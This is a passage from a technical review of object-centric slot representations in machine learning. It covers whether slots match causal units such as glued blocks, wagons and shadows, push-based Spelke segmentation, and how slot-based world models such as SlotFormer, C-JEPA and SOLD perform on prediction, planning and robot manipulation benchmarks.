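If training gives the blocks separate slots with probability $p$, the learner is right with probability $p$ in the loose world and $1-p$ in the glued one. Its average accuracy across the two worlds is therefore one half for any $p$. More images or a larger network can change $p$ but not this average. Pretrained features can't change the average either if the same pretrained network is used in both worlds.

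This is consistent with the theorem of Brady and colleagues. In these images, one shared position determines where both blocks appear, so their pixels share information and they count as a single irreducible object. That is correct for the glued world but wrong for the loose one. The theorem would apply to the loose blocks as two objects only if every combination of their positions could occur. Some images would then show a gap between the blocks, which would distinguish the loose world from the glued one.

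The same problem affects causal inference in general. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that all three can produce the same data on storks and births.

*Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey of robots that learn by touching things, describes two Lego blocks on a table. A robot that only moves its camera or zooms in learns little about how many blocks there are or how they are attached. If it watches a person lift the top block, it learns that there are two, but it might still wrongly infer a sliding joint between them. If it pulls the block itself, it can also feel the force and discover that the blocks were firmly attached and then separated.

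### Motion and chosen actions

Infants seem to treat touching objects as one unit until they see them move separately. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989) found that infants reached for the outer edges of two adjacent objects, as if they were one object, but reached for the nearer one when a gap in depth separated them. *Gestalt relations and object perception* reports that infants of 3 and 5 months perceived two adjacent objects of different colours, textures and shapes as one unit when the objects were still or moved together, but as two when they moved differently.

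Two blocks that move separately can't be glued together, but blocks that move together are only more likely to be glued. Suppose the blocks are equally likely at first to be glued or loose, and loose blocks happen to move together in half of all pushes. After one push that moves them together, the probability of glue is $1/(1+0.5)=0.67$, and after three it is $1/(1+0.5^3)=0.89$.

Robots use repeated pushes because one push may move two objects together but several may separate them, as *Self-Supervised Unseen Object Instance Segmentation via Long-Term Robot Interaction* (2023) notes. *RISeg* (2024) tested a robot on cluttered toy food of similar shapes and colours. Two or three pushes of 2 cm per scene gave much better segmentation than MSMFormer, a segmentation network.

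The direction of a push also matters. Pushing the red block straight towards the blue one moves both blocks in either world, while pushing it sideways mostly moves the red block alone if there is no glue. *WhatIf* (2026) states when recorded actions reveal their effects. With $h$ for the recorded history and $s'$ for the next state, the result is

$$p(s'\mid h,a)=p(s'\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a)),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone imposes action $a$ from outside. The main conditions are that nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and that the recordings include the action in question. A robot that always pushes red towards blue can meet the condition about hidden influences perfectly and still have no evidence about a sideways push.

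Demonstrations by someone else can narrow the problem. *CausalWAM* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model can recover the hidden variables that determine a demonstrator's actions and separate them from irrelevant ones, such as the look of a tablecloth. The model needs no interventions, but it recovers the relevant variables as one group, without dividing them into objects. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the two blocks are one unit.

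### Running the same moment twice

A simulator allows a more direct comparison. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save a simulator's complete state and run it twice, once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, usually doing nothing. Since everything else is the same, the difference between the slots in the two runs is the effect of the action:

$$\Delta z=z^{a}-z^{a_\varnothing}.$$

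The share of the immediate change that falls on slot $i$ is $\|\Delta z^i\|^2/\sum_j\|\Delta z^j\|^2$. If a sideways push moves only the red block, the shares for red and blue are 1 and 0. If the blocks are glued and both slots change equally, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, a sign that the slots have divided one unit. (This is different from hiding a slot from the model, as C-JEPA does, which leaves the events in the world unchanged.)

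Resani and Shi tested the idea on an artificial system of four objects in a ring, each affecting the next. The system also has three nuisance variables, which correlate with the action during training although the action does not affect them. The model had to choose the slot where each action enters. When trained only to choose a single slot, it chose a nuisance variable in every test case. Adding a loss on the total effect did not help, since the model could still pass the effect from the wrong slot to the right one. When the immediate shares were also used as training targets, the model chose the correct object in 99.95% of cases.

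This result depends on slots that already match the objects, a simulator that can restore a saved state exactly, and a short time between observations. If one loose block hits another before the next observation, both will have changed, and they may look glued together. Resani and Shi do not try to recover causal variables from pixels.

### Do perfect twins occur in natural data?

The glued-blocks argument assumes that two worlds produce exactly the same images, which may rarely be true of natural data. Loose blocks usually lie apart some of the time. If they are apart in 1% of images, the chance of seeing no gap in 300 independent images is $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. Schölkopf and colleagues make the related point that vision generally relies on the absence of accidental coincidences, such as a shadow's edge lining up exactly with a change in texture.

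Attachment is also often visible. In *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, infants who saw a toy attached to a rake grasped the rake without hesitation and retrieved the toy every time, from the first trial. A model trained on many scenes could similarly learn what handles, hinges and screws usually do, and apply that to a new image.

This reply weakens the argument in the case of everyday objects but does not remove the problem. Glue, magnets and locks are often invisible, and some separable things almost never appear apart. Experience with other scenes lets the learner make a best guess, but that guess will be wrong in unusual cases.

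A slot model may also fail to use the evidence in its images. If each slot stores one feature vector, as in the earlier formula for squared error, images with a gap between the blocks do not push the model any further towards separating them. Real slots also have to store outlines, and two blocks that move independently are harder to describe in one slot. This pushes the model somewhat towards separating the blocks, but may not outweigh the effect of colour or category.

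### Segments defined by a push

Venkatesh and colleagues build the idea of joint motion into the definition of a segment. They named Spelke segments after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and define them as groups of pixels that move together when something pushes them, regardless of category. Their model, SpelkeNet, learned to predict optical flow from a single image, mainly by training on about 7,000 hours of internet video. It finds a segment as follows:

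1. It estimates which places in the image would be likely to move while the camera stays still, and one of these is chosen.
2. It adds a "virtual poke", a small movement at that place, and predicts how everything else would move.
3. It repeats this with pokes in several directions, and averages how well each pixel's predicted motion agrees with the poke:
$$\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R} f^{(r)}\cdot E^{(r)}[u],$$
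where $f^{(r)}$ is poke $r$ and $E^{(r)}[u]$ is the predicted motion at pixel $u$.
4. It keeps the pixels whose average is above a threshold.

Suppose the pokes are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. A pixel on the poked object moves with each poke and scores $(1+1)/2=1$. A nearby leaf that drifts by $(0.5,0)$ both times scores $(0.5-0.5)/2=0$.

Venkatesh and colleagues created SpelkeBench, a set of 500 images, to test the model. They made most of it by removing regions such as sky and fixtures such as sinks from existing annotations. In the table, recall is the share of true segments found and precision is the share of predicted segments that are correct, both averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. SAM 2 is a later version of Segment Anything, and ProMerge is a method trained without human masks.

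| Model | Recall, point given | mIoU, point given | Recall, no point | Precision, no point | mIoU, no point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| ProMerge | – | – | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| SpelkeNet | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

SpelkeNet segments objects better than SAM 2 when given a point on the object. When both have to find every segment without a point, SAM 2 finds more of them but also outputs many regions that do not move separately. Spelke segments were also more useful for moving objects within photographs. With the same editing model, the moved object overlapped its true new position with an IoU of 0.78 using Spelke segments and 0.63 using Segment Anything's masks.

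A virtual poke only predicts what would move. If glued blocks and loose blocks produce the same image, SpelkeNet must make the same predictions for both, based on how such things usually move in its training videos. The benchmark has a similar limit, because people judged what would move by looking only at the images.

Moving together is also a matter of degree, since a person's hand can move alone or with the whole body. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), which introduced the approach that SpelkeNet extends, therefore suggests estimating how often two points move together across many possible scenes.

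Which things move together can also depend on which one is pushed. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom object in a stack, the segment included everything it supported. Lifting a plate also lifts the napkin on it, but lifting the napkin doesn't move the plate. To divide a whole scene into segments, their method measures how similarly each pair of pixels moves across all pokes. This measure is symmetric, so it cannot show that the plate carries the napkin and not the other way round.

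### Where slots and causes come apart

A hand and the hammer it holds move together, so a model that relies on motion may put both in one slot. They stop moving together when the person lets go. A robot watching the person needs to represent the hand and hammer as one unit to predict the next blow, but needs to represent the hammer separately to plan how to take it from the person.

In a train of wagons, the unit on which a pull acts depends on how far the first wagon is pulled. If each coupling has 5 cm of slack, pulling the first wagon 3 cm moves only that wagon. Pulling it 12 cm moves the second wagon 7 cm and the third 2 cm, while the rest stay still. *Act the Part* (2021) describes a system that finds the parts of jointed objects by holding an object in one place and pushing it in another. Holding the first wagon while pushing the second would show that they can move relative to each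 other.

A cup's shadow has an outline and can move smoothly across a table, so a slot may represent it as an object. But pushing can't move the shadow. It is an effect of the cup, the lamp and the surface under it, and changes only when one of them does.

The opposite problem occurs when one cause changes many slots. Suppose a lamp shines on five objects and a wall, each with its own slot. Dimming the lamp changes the brightness stored in all six slots. At the extreme, a change in lighting alters every pixel. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore suggest that a causal description should combine objects with other mechanisms, such as lighting and viewing direction.

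Even an approximate list of the units in a heap of sand depends on the tool that moves it, because nothing in the heap marks the divisions beforehand. A finger moves some of the grains near it, a shovel takes a larger portion, and a truck can carry away the whole heap.

One object can also have properties with separate causes. A blacksmith can move an iron bar without heating it, or heat it without moving it. If the bar's colour shows its temperature, a slot can store both position $p$ and temperature $t$. But slot identifiability allows the slot to store them in any form, including as $p+t$ and $p-t$. Heating the bar then changes both numbers, even though the slot represents exactly one object.

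### Separating the properties of one object

Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, use small changes to separate such properties. They train on pairs of images, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in one property of one object. The method builds on an earlier theorem by Ahuja and colleagues for encoders $f$ that minimise

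$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|f(x)+\delta-f(x')\|^2\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the properties. The theorem guarantees that each number in $f(x)$ corresponds to one true property, up to order, scale and a constant shift. It requires that the image determines the latents, that each change affects only one property, and that there are at least as many independent kinds of change as properties.

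Identical objects, such as the two cups in the earlier list of everyday scenes, break the first requirement. The encoder can also lose track of which object has changed. Mansouri and colleagues therefore use slot attention with MESH to separate the objects, then a small network to turn each slot into a list of properties. They assume that objects cover separate pixels and that each object's pixels determine its properties.

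A matching step then finds the changed object by choosing the pair of slots, one from before the change and one from after, that best fits the change. Suppose two balls are at positions 2 and 7, one moves by 3, and the new slots hold 7 and 5. Matching 2 to 5 gives no error, since $2+3=5$, and every other match gives some error.

A slot-based model uses the same encoder for every object, so what it learns from a change to one object applies to the others. With four objects and five properties each, it needs five kinds of change, while an encoder that puts the whole scene in one vector needs 20. In general, slots divide the number of kinds needed by the number of objects.

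The experiments used artificial images, and the model did not receive the size of each change as input. The table gives the average correlation between each true property and its matching learned number, for position, colour, size and rotation. A correlation of 1 is perfect.

| Images | Method | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Slots with sparse changes | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
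| Flat shapes | Main directions of variation in ordinary slots | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Flat shapes | One vector, objects distinguishable | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flat shapes | One vector, objects interchangeable | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 3D shapes | Slots with sparse changes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3D shapes | Main directions of variation in ordinary slots | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

When the objects are interchangeable, the single vector's score is roughly inversely proportional to their number. Ordinary slots score much higher. A linear map trained with labels recovered every property perfectly from these slots, so they contained the right information, and the sparse changes helped sort it into separate numbers.

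The evidence covers only two to four objects on plain backgrounds, and the ordinary slots were trained only once. The method also depends on the slots dividing the scene into the right objects. If two blocks glued together had separate slots, one push would change the position in both, but the method assumes that only one property of one object changes.

### Changes before contact

A causal unit should also respond to another only when the two interact. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, tested this with DLPWM, a world model that uses latent particles instead of slots. Each particle stores an object's position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance as separate latents. They trained the model on simulated scenes in which a robot arm has to lift an object.

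DLPWM reconstructed images about as well as DreamerV3, a world model without separate object representations, and slightly better by some measures. But its policies did worse than DreamerV3's. They learned to reach the object but struggled to grasp and lift it. Ferraro and colleagues examined the latents around each contact and found that the arm's proximity was enough to change the object's latent position, scale and appearance, starting up to ten frames before the arm touched it.

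Ferraro and colleagues suspect that these shifts made the policies unstable, but they did not test whether correcting the shifts improves grasping. The policy results come from two random seeds, and the analysis of the latents covers ten episodes with 39 contacts. The arm could also have partly hidden or shaded the object as it approached. That would explain a change in the object's appearance, but grasping the object still requires its correct position. They propose giving the policy a running average of each object's latents, which would smooth out brief disturbances.

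### Objects by default, or units for a purpose?

Some researchers treat objects as natural candidates for causal variables. Schölkopf and colleagues write that objects "in principle permit separate interventions". Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, show how much dividing an environment into objects can simplify causal learning. They assume that objects of the same class follow the same rules, so swapping two identical enemies in the game StarCraft does not change how anything else behaves. Their model then learns one set of rules for each class instead of one for each object.

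The computation needed to find causal links among $n$ variables normally grows as $n^3$. In Yu and colleagues' method, it grows as $Nmn$, where $N$ is the number of objects and $m$ is the number of kinds of property. A hundred objects of one class with three properties each have 300 variables, so the computation falls from about 27 million units to 90,000. Their model also predicted better than earlier causal models on large tasks. But they take the objects from the simulator or from human knowledge, so their results show that objects are useful without showing that a model can discover them.

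On the other view, the right units depend on what someone can do and wants to achieve. Two parts belong to the same unit, for a given set of actions, if every action that moves one moves the other with it. The glued blocks are then one unit for someone with bare hands and two for someone with a chisel. Schölkopf and colleagues also write that the appropriate level of detail depends on the tasks and available interventions. Mansouri and colleagues likewise call their definition of an object a pragmatic approximation.

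The two views are compatible if a system treats objects as default units and revises them based on the effects of actions. A mug is a good default unit because it moves as one piece under any push strong enough to overcome friction but too weak to break it, so the same division serves many tasks. A heap of sand has no comparable range of pushes, and in a train with loose couplings, the number of cars that move separately depends on how far the train is pulled.

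To correct its default division of a scene, a model must be able to change that division after acting. *Embodied Uncertainty-Aware Object Segmentation* (2024) does this for rigid objects by keeping several possible segmentations of a scene and updating their probabilities as a robot pokes things. It suggests that finding a single exact segmentation may be both difficult and unnecessary. A standard slot model produces one division of each image and has no comparable way to revise it when a push makes the regions in two slots move as one.

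## Do slots improve prediction and control?

Slots help most when a task depends on comparing several objects or ignoring irrelevant ones. On simpler tasks, strong models without slots often do as well or better, although planning with slots can take much less computation. The evidence comes mainly from world models, which predict how a scene will change, usually given an agent's actions.

A world model over slots has three stages. An encoder such as SAVi turns each frame into slots. A transformer takes the slots from the last few frames, along with any actions, and predicts the next slots. A planner or a learned policy then uses these predictions to choose actions.

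### Predicting slots with a transformer

Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, built the standard version of the predictor. They first train a slot encoder on the videos, then train SlotFormer on the slots it produces. SlotFormer works as follows:

1. It takes the slots from several frames and adds a vector to each that marks its time step. All slots from one frame get the same vector, so their order doesn't matter.
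2. A transformer compares all these slots with each other and computes a change to each slot in the latest frame. Adding the change gives the predicted slot, which keeps each slot on the same object.
3. The predicted slots join the input, the oldest frame drops out, and the process repeats.

Small errors can build up over many steps. Wu and colleagues therefore make the model continue from its own predictions during training, as it has to at test time. With $N$ slots and $K$ predicted frames, the main loss is

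$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|\hat s^{\,n}_{T+k}-s^{\,n}_{T+k}\|^2.$$

Later models such as SlotPi change the predictor but keep this general scheme.

The most direct test of slots replaced them with patch tokens and kept the same kind of transformer. On CLEVRER, the slot version scored 0.11 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference from the true video (lower is better). The patch version scored 0.18 and often got objects' colours and motion wrong. Its patch tokens came from an image compressor, not from pretrained features like DINO's, so they were weaker than those in more recent models.

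SlotFormer's predictions also raised accuracy on questions about what would happen next, from 87.3% to 93.3% on CLEVRER and from 65.2% to 67.1% on Physion, where people scored 74.7%.

In PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional puzzles, the player places a red ball so that a green ball touches a target. Wu and colleagues used SlotFormer to rank 10,000 possible placements. It scored 82.0 on a measure that rewards solving puzzles in few attempts, but a classifier given only the slots of the first frame scored 80.7. Most of the performance therefore came from recognising promising starting positions rather than from simulating what happened next. The best method with access to true object masks scored 86.2.

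### Hiding objects during training

A model can predict most frames fairly well by continuing each object's own motion, because collisions are rare. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to make the model rely more on interactions between objects. Their model, C-JEPA, is a joint embedding predictive architecture, so it predicts representations instead of pixels.

During training, C-JEPA hides some objects' slots in every past frame except the earliest, $t_0$. It replaces the slot of a hidden object $i$ at time $\tau$ with

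$$\tilde z^{\,i}_\tau=\phi(z^{\,i}_{t_0})+e_\tau,$$

where $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ marks the time. The earliest slot identifies the missing object. The model then has to recover the hidden slots from the other objects and predict all the future slots. If a white ball suddenly changes direction, for example, its path gives evidence about the hidden red ball that it hit. At test time, the model sees all the past slots.

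The next table shows accuracy, in percent, on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, such as what would happen without a particular object.

| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

Hiding objects can help a great deal, but the best number to hide depends on the encoder. With SAVi slots, hiding four objects was worse than hiding none. C-JEPA's best score with these slots was 60.2%, compared with 47.3% for SlotFormer.

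C-JEPA predicts how the actual video continues and does not simulate the scene with an object removed. A separate network, trained on labelled answers, uses the resulting slots to answer the question. The improvement suggests that the slots carry more useful information about interactions, but not that the model can predict an alternative course of events.

### Is hiding a slot an intervention?

Nam and colleagues call hiding slots a "latent intervention on predictor observability". They argue that it resembles a counterfactual question because the model must infer an object's state without seeing it, but they also say that it doesn't change the process that generates the data. By "causal", they mean predictive links from past to future, and they do not claim to identify true causes. Later papers cite theirs with "latent interventions" in the subtitle, but the conference version has "latent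 masking".

This is not an intervention in the sense of a structural causal model. Suppose one switch controls two lamps, A and B, and is on half the time. A model that has to fill in lamp A when it is hidden can learn to copy lamp B, since

$$p(A\text{ on}\mid B\text{ on})=1.$$

If someone connects lamp B to a battery, it stays on whatever the switch does, and

$$p(A\text{ on}\mid \mathrm{do}(B\text{ on}))=0.5.$$

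Hiding lamp A more often would not teach the model this difference, because all its training targets would still come from videos in which the lamps match. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that to recover a hidden object, a model may need variables that are effects of the object or share a hidden cause with it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) likewise distinguishes dividing a state into objects from modelling how interventions change that state.

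Hiding slots during training could still improve predictions about actions if the patterns the model learns happen to reflect real interactions. Resani and Shi compared hiding slots with actual interventions, using their method of running a simulator twice from the same saved state. In their artificial four-object system, a model trained by hiding slots predicted the effects of actions with a mean squared error of 0.0015. Adding a loss on the measured effects cut the error to 0.00035, but this result comes from one random seed.

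That loss also gives the model extra information, so their experiments on pixels included a fairer control, which trained on both runs as ordinary examples but never compared them. Training on the difference between the runs reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%. This model stored the whole scene in one vector, so the benefit came from the interventions and did not require slots. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not.

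### Planning with slots, patches or one vector

Push-T is a common test of planning, in which a disc-shaped agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Nam and colleagues plan with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Sample 300 sequences of actions and use the world model to predict where each one leads.
2. Keep the 30 sequences whose predicted final slots are closest to the slots of the goal image.
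3. Sample new sequences around these, and repeat for 30 rounds.

The main alternative to them is *DINO-WM* (2024), which plans the same way but predicts DINOv2's patch features without using slots. The table shows how many numbers each model uses to describe a time step.

| Model | Numbers per time step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 75,264 | 91.3 |
| DINO-WM's predictor, with slots | 768 | 60.7 |
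| C-JEPA's predictor, no slots hidden | 768 | 76.0 |
| C-JEPA | 768 | 88.7 |

Replacing patches with slots lowered success by about 31 points. A different predictor and hidden slots recovered most of the loss, but the slot model never exceeded DINO-WM's success rate. Its advantage is speed. It took 673 seconds to plan and run 50 episodes, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

Models can also plan with less compute without using slots. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) represents each frame as a single vector of 192 numbers and trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels. In the paper's tests, its model, LeWM, plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and slightly worse on OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube.

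A linear probe on LeWM's vector predicted the block's location with a correlation of 0.986, so one vector can represent this scene well. The binding problem is mild in Push-T because there is only one agent and one block. Some of the vector's numbers can encode the agent and others the block, which would be much harder with several interchangeable blocks.

### Do better slots lead to better plans?

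*Better Slots, Better Worlds* tests whether the usual segmentation scores predict planning success. It trains the same kind of world model on checkpoints from different stages of a SlotContrast encoder's training, keeping the planner fixed. On Push-T, planning success correlated at 0.96 with video FG-ARI and 0.94 with video mBO.

On OGBench-Cube, success levelled off early. The large robot arm dominates both scores there, while the small cube that matters for the task contributes little. The test also leaves less room for improvement, because random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on Push-T.

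Only the encoder changed between checkpoints, so the correlation is good evidence that further training made the encoder more useful for planning. It does not show that cleaner masks were the reason, because slots may also become steadier and encode position more precisely during training. Suppose FG-ARI rises through 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 over five checkpoints, while a score for position accuracy rises through 0.1, 0.35, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8. The two scores correlate at 0.99, so each would predict planning success almost equally well even if only position mattered. Successive checkpoints of one encoder are also very similar, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independently trained encoders.

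A better test would compare encoders that differ in mask quality but store positions equally well. The paper includes one other encoder, VideoSAUR, which split objects between slots and mixed them with the background but still reached 74.7%, ten points below SlotContrast. DINO-WM succeeds on Push-T without any slots, so planning on that task does not require good object masks.

The paper then tests whether good slots remove the need for C-JEPA's other additions, which are hidden slots and proprioception (a direct reading of the agent's own state). The table gives success rates on Push-T in percent.

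| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

SlotContrast without either addition scored 84.7%, and the full C-JEPA recipe with VideoSAUR scored 85.3%. Over three runs of 50 goals each, the difference is one success in 150.

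Hiding slots helped only when the encoder was weak and the model had proprioception. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* suggests that the model uses proprioception as a shortcut instead of learning how objects interact. This makes sense on Push-T, where proprioception gives the agent's position even when its slot is hidden. Without it, the model has to infer that position from the agent's earliest slot, the agent's actions and the block's motion.

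But this doesn't explain C-JEPA's improvement on CLEVRER, which has no proprioception. CLEVRER videos show up to six objects at once, so the other objects can provide much more information about a hidden one. Hiding slots may therefore help in scenes with many interactions even if it is unnecessary on Push-T.

### New colours, cameras and shapes

A common argument for slots is that they should help a model handle changes absent from its training data. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested this by changing one property of the scene at a time. When objects in Push-T had new colours, the SlotContrast model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three models, especially LeWM.

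On OGBench-Cube, the SlotContrast model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWM performed fairly well when the cube or the arm changed, but its success rate fell close to that of random actions when the floor had a new colour or the camera was turned by five degrees.

Both robust models use frozen pretrained features, which are probably the main source of their robustness, according to the paper. The slot model's small advantage on Push-T could also come from its features, since it used DINOv3 while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

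Every model failed on Push-T when the agent or the block changed shape, for example when the T became an L or a square, so slots gave no advantage. Unlike a new colour, a new shape changes where the agent touches the block and how the block turns. Slots may represent the new block accurately, but the predictor still has to predict what a push will do to it. Changing the shape is therefore a harder and more important test of whether a model has learned about causes than changing the colour.

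### Learning a policy from imagined slots

A world model can also be used to train a policy, which chooses actions without searching through many plans. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) uses SAVi slots to predict what a robot will see and what rewards it will receive. It then trains the policy on these predicted sequences, 15 steps at a time.

The table compares SOLD with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two strong world models without slots, and with a version of SOLD that has an ordinary image encoder. Each scene contains plainly coloured objects. In some tasks the target is always red, and in others it is the object whose colour differs from the rest. Results are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

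| Task | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red object | 97.9 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 |
| Reach the reddest object | 91.1 | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 |
| Push the red block | 82.8 | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Pick up the red block | 85.8 | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 |
| Reach the odd one out | 91.8 | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 |
| Reach the only colour that appears once | 69.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 |
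| Push the odd one out | 80.6 | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| Pick up the odd one out | 56.4 | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 |

Slots help a lot when the robot has to compare colours before reaching. When the target is always red, DreamerV3 is better at both pushing and picking up. The slot-based model SOLD leads in picking up the odd one out, but that lead is uncertain because the scores had standard deviations of 25 points for SOLD and 36 for DreamerV3.

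Comparing SOLD with its version without slots probably exaggerates the benefit of slots. That version pushed the odd block correctly only 10.5% of the time, while DreamerV3, which also has no slots, did so 70.0% of the time. The rest of SOLD's design may work badly with an ordinary encoder.

These scenes also suit an encoder trained on pixels, since each block has one colour. But SOLD also succeeded every time at two tasks with more complicated objects, pressing a button and using a hammer. It did less well on two tasks with no clear division into objects, with returns of 497 and 645 out of a possible 1,000.

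The encoder has to keep learning along with the policy. Mosbach and colleagues first trained it on random movements, which rarely lift a block off the table. When they then froze the encoder, blocks dissolved in its reconstructions as the robot lifted them. Training the encoder further fixed this. DLPWM, the particle-based world model discussed earlier, also had trouble with lifting.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, an agent that learns its slots and policy together, with no separate pretraining. STICA stores the unchanging background in its own vector and estimates which slots matter for each decision. Nishimoto and Matsubara report that it learns faster and performs better than leading agents on two benchmarks, including Safety Gym, where an agent must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

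In STICA, "causality" means dependence between tokens, not causal inference. If a flag always stood beside the goal, STICA could give the flag's slot a high weight even though moving the flag would not change the reward. Its results are evidence that selecting relevant slots helps, but they do not show that the agent has found causes.

### Robot manipulation with distractors

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, tested slots without a world model. They trained a simulated robot arm to imitate 2,000 expert demonstrations of each task, using a single front camera. The policy received either SAVi slots or features from a network without slots, which was either DINO or R3M. R3M was pretrained for robotics on videos of people. The next table gives success rates in percent for SAVi and R3M.

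| Test scene | Push: SAVi | Push: R3M | Pick up: SAVi | Pick up: R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of scene as in training | 69 | 88 | 56 | 0 |
| New distractor colours | 55 | 26 | 44 | 0 |
| New background colours | 60 | 70 | 48 | 0 |
| New distractor sizes | 56 | 76 | 51 | 0 |

R3M was better than SAVi at pushing in three of the four conditions, but new distractor colours cut its success by 62 points. SAVi lost only 14 points, which would make sense if irrelevant objects have their own slots and the policy can ignore them.

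In the picking task, the robot also has to lift the cube to a set position. R3M usually grasped the cube but released it in the wrong place. DINO failed at everything, including pushing. The way the policy used DINO's features was probably at fault, since DINO-WM gets strong results on Push-T. DINO-WM keeps a separate vector for each patch, whereas this test used DINO to produce a single description of the whole image.

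SAVi also learned from images of these same tasks, while Chapin and colleagues froze the other two networks after training on different data. This difference could explain some of SAVi's success, although SAVi was about 25 times smaller. None of the models could place the cube in a bin. With SAVi, the robot carried the cube over the bin but did not let go. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the cube already appeared to be inside when viewed from the front camera.
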